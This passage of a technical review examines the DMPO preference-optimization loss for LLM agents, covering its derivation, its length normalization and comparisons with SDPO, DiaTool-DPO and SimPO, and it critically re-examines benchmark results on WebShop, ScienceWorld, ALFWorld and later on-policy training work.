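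What the penalty does instead follows from the occupancy ratio. The logarithm of that ratio is a sum of log-ratios, and the average log-ratio in a given state is the KL divergence between the two policies there. For attempts of a fixed length $T$, this gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{\text{ref}}\big]=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi(t,T)\;\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big]\Big].$$

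Shi and colleagues do not state this identity, but it follows from just the exchange of sums that produced $\phi$. Shani and colleagues prove a counterpart for whole trajectories, in which every turn has a weight of 1. The occupancy penalty is therefore the ordinary policy penalty with more weight on early turns. Both penalties apply in the states the agent reaches, whereas SFT uses only the expert's states, so the occupancy penalty differs from SFT in this respect but has no advantage over DPO's objective.

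DMPO's closed-form solution may not correspond to any policy. Shi and colleagues attribute this to each state containing the previous one, which restricts how occupancy can move between states. They maintain that the loss still optimizes the objective precisely in many cases.

No policy can attain the closed-form solution on WebShop. The solution multiplies the occupancy of each state-action pair by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Only purchases earn a reward, and a purchase ends the attempt, so this increases the last turn's share of the total occupancy. But in a five-turn attempt, that share is 16% at $\gamma=0.9$ under any policy.

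The loss can still be correct without the closed form, provided that the environment is deterministic and all attempts have the same length $T$. The following check, which is not in the paper, works backward from the last turn. Let $w_t=\gamma^t/N_T$ be the weight of the reward at turn $t$ in the discounted average, and write $\phi_t$ for $\phi(t,T)$. By the identity above, the objective is to maximize the expected value of $\sum_t(w_t r_t-\beta\phi_t\rho_t)$. The last turn is a one-turn problem with penalty coefficient $\beta\phi_{T-1}$, so the solution from single-turn DPO applies. The turn before it is again a one-turn problem, with the value of the next state added to the reward. Continuing back to the start gives, for every turn,

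$$\beta\phi_t\,\rho^*_t=w_t r_t+V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-V_t(s_t),\qquad V_T=0,$$

and the sum over all turns is

$$\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi_t\,\rho^*_t=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}w_t r_t-V_0(s_0).$$

The left side is DMPO's score for the trajectory. Two trajectories of equal length share $V_0(s_0)$, so their scores differ by the difference in their discounted average rewards, which DMPO's preference model compares. The argument works for any positive turn weights if the penalty in the objective uses the same weights. It therefore shows that $\phi$ is a consistent choice but gives no reason to prefer $\phi$ to equal weights.

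If the trajectories differ in length, the proof fails, because $w_t$, $\phi_t$ and therefore $V_0$ all depend on $T$. One repair is to use the same horizon $H$ for every trajectory, at least as long as the longest one. Shorter trajectories are padded to turn $H$ with steps that have no choices and no rewards. Xiong and colleagues mention this padding for their own method. With weights $\phi(t,H)$, the starting values cancel again, whatever the original lengths. As $H$ grows, these weights approach $\gamma^t$. A loss that discounts each log-ratio by $\gamma^t$ would therefore keep DMPO's emphasis on early turns and be exact for unequal lengths in a deterministic environment, without length normalization.

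### Equal lengths and the objections from SDPO

Shi and colleagues present DMPO's ability to handle pairs of unequal length as an advantage over Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), by Hejna and Sadigh, and Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL). Both earlier methods also learn a policy directly from preferences, but their losses, according to Shi and colleagues, accept only pairs of equal length. *SP3O* (2026) reports that earlier work usually compared segments of one shared length $L$ by their undiscounted rewards. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) instead assumes that people judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of optimal behavior, and measures regret with the policy's log-probabilities.

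Two complete attempts at a task can be compared even if their lengths differ. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that regret and total reward imply the same preferences if transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Regret is then $V(s_0)$ minus the total reward, so $V(s_0)$ again cancels when the two segments are compared.

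Kong and colleagues keep the lengths equal by changing the data. Their method, segment-level DPO (SDPO), trains agents for social conversations such as negotiations. GPT-4o finds a turn in a poor conversation where the agent could have done better. The agent then continues the conversation five times from just before that turn, and the best continuation becomes the preferred one if it beats the original. GPT-4o selects the segment that made this continuation better, usually three turns, and SDPO pairs it with a segment of the same length from the poor conversation. The loss is trajectory-level DPO on these two segments.

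One of Kong and colleagues' two objections to DMPO is that it counts the discount $\gamma^t$ twice, once in the occupancy measure and once in the preference model, which multiplies each reward by $\gamma^t$. This objection is mistaken because the reward depends on the ratio $d^*/d^{\text{ref}}$, where $\gamma^t$ cancels. DMPO's objective is a discounted average of rewards, so the preference model that matches it uses the same discount.

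SDPO's derivation has a gap. Kong and colleagues add up the occupancy log-ratios without a discount and arrive at a loss that weights every turn equally, but for three turns this sum gives the actions weights of 3, 2 and 1. The argument from state values would justify equal weights if the segments ran to the end of the conversation and the other speaker were predictable. Making the segments equally long does not meet either condition, because SDPO still usually cuts off the closing turns, which leaves the value of each segment's final state in the comparison, and the other speaker is a language model that samples its replies.

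Kong and colleagues' other objection is that DMPO normalizes for length without proving that this is legitimate, and they are right. Shi and colleagues divide by $N_T$ to remove $Z$, but the division also changes which trajectories the model predicts people will prefer. With $\gamma=0.9$, a perfect purchase after ten turns has a discounted average reward of 0.059, while the failed chair purchase, with a reward of 0.33 after four turns, has 0.070. The preference model therefore ranks the overpriced chairs above a slow but perfect purchase.

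### The length bias that remains

Normalization does not make DMPO neutral to length either. Although the weights on the rewards sum to one, the weights $\phi(t,T)$ on the log-ratios in the loss sum to 2.79 for a five-turn trajectory and 6.11 for a fifteen-turn one at $\gamma=0.9$. If all log-ratios are equal, the longer trajectory's score is more than twice as large.

*DiaTool-DPO* (Jung, Lee et al., 2025) addresses this bias in assistants that call software tools. Such an assistant should ask for missing details before making a call and decline requests that no tool can serve. In the pairs that teach it to ask, the preferred dialogue is always longer (4.1 turns on average, against 2.8) because the rejected one skips questions. In the pairs that teach it to decline, the preferred dialogue is always shorter (one turn, against an average of 2.3). The turn counts alone therefore raise the margin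 in the first kind of pair and lower it in the second.

Their remedy is to divide each turn's weight by the sum of the weights,

$$\psi(T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi(t,T),$$

so that every trajectory has a total weight of one. They use the older formula for $\phi$, which makes the imbalance worse, with sums of 3.21 for five turns and 9.89 for fifteen at $\gamma=0.9$. They also subtract a constant from the difference between the two scores. The preferred dialogue must then lead by more than this constant before the model's implied probability of the correct preference exceeds one half.

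However, dividing by $\psi$ reintroduces $Z$. The $\beta\log Z$ in the two scores becomes $\beta\log Z/\psi(T_w)$ and $\beta\log Z/\psi(T_l)$, which generally differ when the lengths do. Jung and colleagues do not discuss this. It matters little, since the cancellation at unequal lengths relied on a closed form that may be unattainable.

### The claim to explain SimPO

Shi and colleagues claim to explain the length normalization in SimPO, which scores a single answer by the average log-probability of its tokens and has no reference policy. In DMPO, the constant $Z$ comes from the penalty for straying from the reference policy, so SimPO has no such constant to remove. SimPO also gives each of an answer's $n$ tokens a weight of $1/n$, whereas DMPO's weights start at 1 and decline if we treat each token as a turn. If we treat the whole answer as one turn, DMPO does not normalize for length.

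SimPO can be read more charitably as using a uniform reference policy, which gives each of the $K$ tokens in the vocabulary probability $1/K$. Every token then adds $\log K$ to the answer's log-ratio. Dividing by the answer's length $n$ leaves a single $\log K$, which cancels between answers of any length. This resembles Shi and colleagues' argument, but the cancellation requires the weights to have the same sum at every length, which is true of SimPO's weights but not DMPO's.

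Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, derive SimPO's normalization without a partition function. They look for the single probability that best approximates all the token probabilities in an answer. If they measure the error with KL divergence, the logarithm of this probability is the average of the tokens' log-probabilities, which is SimPO's score. With the Itakura-Saito divergence, they instead get the total log-probability plus a term proportional to the answer's length.

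## What the experiments found, in the original paper and in later comparisons

### Three text environments and two small models

Besides WebShop, Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on two environments in which the agent types commands into a simulated world. ScienceWorld has elementary science experiments, and the reward depends on how many subgoals the agent completes. ALFWorld has household chores, such as putting a hot mug in a coffee machine, and the reward is 1 for a finished chore and 0 otherwise. Both have a "seen" test set that resembles the training tasks and an "unseen" one with new variations. Shi and colleagues reused the data and test sets of Song and colleagues, who give the example of an agent that practices boiling water and then has to boil lead.

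| Environment | Training tasks | Seen test tasks | Unseen test tasks | Average turns per expert trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 1,938 | 200 | none | 4.9 |
| ScienceWorld | 1,483 | 194 | 241 | 14.4 |
| ALFWorld | 3,321 | 140 | 134 | 10.1 |

The two base models, Llama-2 and Mistral, are small models from 2023. Shi and colleagues list the model size and the simulated tasks as limitations. The rejected trajectories are the SFT model's degenerate attempts in the noisy setting and its other attempts in the clean setting. All scores below are average rewards, and the DPO, ETO and DMPO scores that Shi and colleagues measured are averaged over three random seeds.

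### Noisy pairs

| Base model | Loss | WebShop | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | DPO | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.576 | **0.474** | 0.540 |
| Llama-2 | DMPO | **0.666** | **0.619** | **0.584** | 0.433 | **0.550** |
| Mistral | DPO | 0.637 | 0.700 | 0.629 | **0.745** | 0.883 |
| Mistral | DMPO | **0.643** | **0.708** | **0.651** | 0.742 | **0.888** |

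DMPO scores higher in eight of the ten comparisons, by 0.005 to 0.025. It scores lower on the seen ALFWorld tasks with both models, and the gap there with Llama-2 (0.041) is the largest difference in the table. Its average lead across all ten comparisons is 0.006.

Some of these differences amount to very few tasks. Each unseen ALFWorld chore is worth 0.0075, so Mistral's lead of 0.005 there is less than one chore. Llama-2's deficit on the seen chores is about six chores. Scores usually vary by less than 0.01 between seeds, but every seed is tested on the same tasks, so this variation doesn't include the effect of which tasks happen to be in the test set. For an agent that finishes about half of 140 chores, that effect alone gives a standard error of about 0.04. The error in the difference between two agents is probably smaller, since both attempt the same chores.

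Shi and colleagues attribute DMPO's lead to its emphasis on early turns, where the expert's actions are good and the rejected trajectory is not yet very noisy. That may be right, but the base model matters far more than the loss. Replacing Llama-2 with Mistral raises DMPO's score on unseen ALFWorld tasks from 0.550 to 0.888.

Noisy pairs may also have made Llama-2 worse at ALFWorld. After SFT alone, the same model scored 0.600 on the seen tasks and 0.672 on the unseen ones in Song and colleagues' experiments, well above its scores with either loss here. Shi and colleagues' main results include no SFT score for ALFWorld, so the lower scores could also come from a weaker starting model.

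### Clean pairs and two versions of the baseline

For the clean setting, Shi and colleagues report results with Llama-2 on WebShop and ScienceWorld only. They reran SFT and ETO and copied the other baeline results from Song and colleagues. The next table shows the SFT and ETO results from both papers, along with two of the copied baselines. Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains on the expert data plus the agent's own successful attempts, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

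| Method | Who ran it | WebShop | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Shi and colleagues | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| SFT | Song and colleagues | 0.631 | 0.674 | 0.530 |
| RFT | Song and colleagues | 0.636 | 0.716 | 0.543 |
| PPO | Song and colleagues | 0.642 | 0.594 | 0.517 |
| ETO | Shi and colleagues | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
| ETO | Song and colleagues | 0.674 | **0.738** | **0.650** |
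| DMPO | Shi and colleagues | **0.701** | 0.724 | 0.617 |

DMPO beats the rerun of ETO in all three columns, but only its lead of 0.039 on seen ScienceWorld tasks is more than a few thousandths. Against ETO's originally published scores, DMPO wins on WebShop and loses on both ScienceWorld sets. A rerun by the same team is normally the fairer baseline, and the two teams' SFT models differed, scoring 0.568 and 0.674 on seen ScienceWorld tasks. The published ETO scores therefore don't refute DMPO's lead, but they differ from the rerun's by up to 0.053, which is more than DMPO's largest lead over the rerun.

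Tuning could also account for part of DMPO's lead. DMPO has 90 possible settings, from nine values of $\beta$ and ten of $\gamma$, while DPO has no $\gamma$ to tune. The paper's table of datasets lists training and test tasks but no validation tasks. If Shi and colleagues picked the best setting by its test score, DMPO had more chances than DPO to score well by luck.

Shi and colleagues miscopied one row, giving the untuned Llama-2 scores of 0.380 and 0.310 on ScienceWorld, where Song and colleagues report 3.8 and 3.1 out of 100, or 0.038 and 0.031. The lower figures must be correct. Song and colleagues chose WebShop for an experiment without expert data because the untuned model did relatively well there, and its WebShop score was only 17.9. The claim that every fine-tuning method improved on the base model by "at least 49%" results from this error, since 0.568 is 49% above 0.380. With the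 correct figures, the smallest improvement is about 250%, for SFT on WebShop. The error therefore understates the benefit of fine-tuning but does not affect the comparison between DMPO and ETO.

Data quality has the clearest effect in these experiments. Training on clean instead of noisy pairs raises DMPO's score with Llama-2 from 0.666 to 0.701 on WebShop, from 0.619 to 0.724 on seen ScienceWorld tasks, and from 0.584 to 0.617 on unseen ones. On each of the three test sets, this gain is larger than the gain from switching from DPO or ETO to DMPO in either setting. Filtering the rejected trajectories is therefore probably the best first step for anyone with limited time to improve such an agent.

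### Varying the discount factor and the length of failures

Shi and colleagues varied $\gamma$ on WebShop and found that both models did best with a smaller $\gamma$ on noisy pairs and a larger one on clean pairs. They explain that a small $\gamma$ gives later turns less weight, which reduces the effect of noise in bad trajectories, whereas the later turns of good rejected trajectories are also useful for training.

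This explanation holds only if the runs used the current weight formula. In a rejected trajectory of ten turns, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.2 cuts the last five turns' share of the total weight from 22% to less than 0.1% under the current formula, but raises it from 32% to 49% under the older one. If the runs used the older formula, the result would mean that nearly equal weights, as in trajectory-level DPO, work best for noisy pairs. DMPO's lead over trajectory-level DPO at a very small $\gamma$ would then have to come from the choice of $\beta$ or from chance.

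The best evidence for DMPO comes from the experiment on trajectory length. Shi and colleagues split the noisy ScienceWorld data into three groups by the maximum length of the rejected trajectories, with the same number of pairs in each, and trained Mistral on each group separately. The DPO agent's score fell rapidly as the rejected trajectories grew longer, while the DMPO agent's score stayed fairly steady.

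They credit length normalization with removing the mismatch between the two trajectories. A simpler explanation may be that the current formula limits a trajectory's total weight, which keeps a long failure from dominating the comparison. The older formula has no such limit, so this result is easier to explain if the code used the current formula. Training with weights of $\gamma^t$ and no normalization could separate the causes, because it would also limit the total weight. If that agent held up equally well on long failures, the normalization would not be what protects DMPO.

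### Reruns on conversations and tool calls

Kong and colleagues ran the most direct independent test of the DMPO loss, because they trained agents with ETO and DMPO on the same pairs. They used the SOTOPIA benchmark, which puts two agents with private goals into a social situation such as a negotiation. GPT-4o rates how far the tested agent achieved its goal, from 0 to 10, and how the relationship changed, from −5 to 5. The tested agent, built on Llama-3.1-8B, talked to a copy of itself in 450 conversations and to two OpenAI models in another 900.

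| Training | Average, all tasks | Average, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.16 | 3.86 |
| DPO on single turns | 5.34 | 4.23 |
| ETO | 5.45 | 4.20 |
| DMPO | 5.43 | 4.11 |
| SDPO | **5.63** | **4.44** |

ETO and DMPO are practically tied on the full set, and on the hard tasks DMPO scores below even single-turn DPO. With a Mistral model the two are nearly tied again, at goal scores of 8.30 for ETO and 8.34 for DMPO when the agent talks to itself. These results come from a single test run, though Kong and colleagues say the scores are stable. SDPO's lead is weaker evidence about the loss functions, because SDPO trains on different data, short segments chosen by GPT-4o.

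Kong and colleagues also tried segments of unequal length. When the preferred segment had three turns and the rejected one had one, the agent's goal score in conversations with itself was 7.77, slightly below the 7.81 it had after SFT. When the rejected segment was longer (three turns against one, or five against three), training collapsed and the agent could no longer hold a conversation. They see this as evidence that the leftover partition function does harm. But a leftover constant only shifts the margin, and it's not obvious why that should cause a collapse only when the rejected segment is longer. A more direct explanation is that the loss raises the probability of preferred turns and lowers that of rejected ones, and these pairs contain more rejected turns.

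In another run, Kong and colleagues kept everything from the first mistake to the end of each conversation, whatever the lengths, and the goal score was 8.19. The argument from state values would lead one to expect this, since unequal lengths are harmless when both trajectories run to the end. Kong and colleagues instead suggest that the mismatch matters less when the segments are closer in relative length.

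Jung and colleagues tested the turn weight $\phi$ on its own. They trained a Llama-3-8B assistant to use software tools, once with plain trajectory-level DPO and once with $\phi$ added. With $\phi$, the score for asking about missing details fell from 0.806 to 0.778, and the other three scores did not change. All their scores on this measure are multiples of 1/36, so the drop probably comes from a single test question. Varying $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.9 made no significant difference. The large gains came when they combined $\phi$ with their own two additions, the division by total weight and the required margin, which raised the score to 0.917. All figures come from a single run.

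They suggest that the benchmark is responsible. It tests each turn separately after a correct history, so early mistakes can't carry over into later turns, which is the problem that extra weight on early turns is meant to prevent. Their choice of formula probably matters too. With the older formula and their $\gamma$ of 0.5, the weights in a four-turn dialogue are 1, 0.93, 0.80 and 0.53, which are so close to equal that a large effect would have been surprising.

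### Weighting turns by confidence

*Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) compares DMPO with ETO on ALFWorld using scores from different experiments. It lists Llama-2 scores of 43.3 on seen tasks and 55.0 on unseen tasks for DMPO, against 68.6 and 72.4 for ETO, and says that DMPO degrades there. The DMPO scores come from Shi and colleagues' noisy setting, while the ETO scores are the ones Song and colleagues published from their own data. The like-for-like comparison is with DPO on the same noisy pairs, which scored 47.4 and 54.0. For ScienceWorld, the same table takes both methods' scores from Shi and colleagues' clean setting, so the DMPO row combines two different experiments.

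Like DMPO, Zhao and colleagues' method, tlm-DRE, gives turns different weights, but it bases them on the SFT model's confidence in each turn rather than on position. Confidence is the average probability the model assigns to the turn's words. Turns above 0.9 get a weight of 0.2, and the rest get 1. In one failed ALFWorld attempt that they examine, the first nine turns are fine and the tenth is the mistake, which is exactly where the SFT model's confidence is low. In a fifteen-turn attempt, DMPO with $\gamma=0.9$ would give the tenth turn a weight of only 0.23, compared with 1 for the harmless first turn.

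Zhao and colleagues also replace the DPO loss with one from imitation learning, but report results for the two changes separately. The following scores, out of 100, are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer model about the same size as Llama-2-7B.

| Training | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.7 | 83.6 | 71.8 | 61.8 |
| ETO | 75.0 | 86.6 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
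| DPO with confidence weights | 74.8 | 87.3 | 72.3 | 63.4 |
| tlm-DRE | **75.5** | **90.1** | **72.7** | **64.5** |

Confidence weights improve on ETO by 3.2 points on seen ScienceWorld tasks and change the other scores by less than one point. DMPO's only sizable gain in the clean setting was also on seen ScienceWorld tasks. These are the longest tasks of the three environments, so turn weights could plausibly matter most there, though the unseen tasks show no comparable gain. Zhao and colleagues did not run DMPO on Qwen2.5, so we can't tell from their results whether weighting by confidence is better than weighting by position.

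### The move to on-policy training

Offline losses such as ETO's and DMPO's were attractive in 2024 partly because PPO, the on-policy alternative, worked poorly. PPO learns from attempts the current model has just made. In Song and colleagues' tests, it lowered Llama-2's score on seen ALFWorld tasks from 60.0 after SFT to 22.1. They attributed the drop to the instability of reinforcement learning, made worse by all-or-nothing rewards.

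Newer on-policy methods are much more effective. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts, so it does not need a second network to estimate values. GiGPO also compares actions that different attempts took in the same state of the environment, so it assigns credit to individual turns based on evidence instead of a fixed schedule. When Zhao and colleagues tested their own agent under GiGPO's conditions, it finished 92.4% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 90.8% for GiGPO and 77.6% for GRPO, all with Qwen2.5-7B. Their text puts the lead over GiGPO at about three points, but their table shows 1.6, or about two of the 120 tasks they count in that test. A good offline method can thus match a good on-policy one on ALFWorld, at least when it has expert trajectories to learn from.

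DMPO's scores are hard to compare with newer ones. GiGPO's protocol allows 50 turns instead of 40 on ALFWorld and 15 instead of 10 on WebShop, and it groups the ALFWorld tasks by type instead of separating seen from unseen. *SAPO* (2026), which introduces another on-policy method, reports an average WebShop score of 73.9 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with RLOO, a relative of GRPO. DMPO's best was 70.1, with a model more than four times as large. But *SAPO*'s results table also gives GPT-4o a score of 31.8 on WebShop, while Song and colleagues measured 63.2 for the older GPT-4, so the two setups clearly differ by more than the number of turns.

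Recent papers on these benchmarks mostly use on-policy methods as baselines. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) uses the same three environments as Shi and colleagues, and its reinforcement learning baselines are PPO, GRPO and GiGPO. *Depth Before Breadth* (November 2026) compares its agent with proprietary models, prompting methods and on-policy training, but not with ETO or DMPO.

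DMPO is still used as a component. In *LiteCoder-Terminal*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 602 synthetic command-line tasks with automatic checks and had a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B model attempt each one twice. When one attempt passed a larger share of the checks than the other, it became the preferred trajectory. DMPO training on these pairs, with the current weight formula, improved the model's results on Terminal Bench 2.0 and Terminal Bench Pro, two tests of command-line work. The tasks are much longer than WebShop purchases, and their expert trajectories average 27.4 turns. Both attempts come from the agent itself, so DMPO can work without expert trajectories as the preferred examples. However, Peng and colleagues were testing whether their synthetic tasks provide a useful training signal, and the improvement doesn't show that DMPO was a better choice than trajectory-level DPO.
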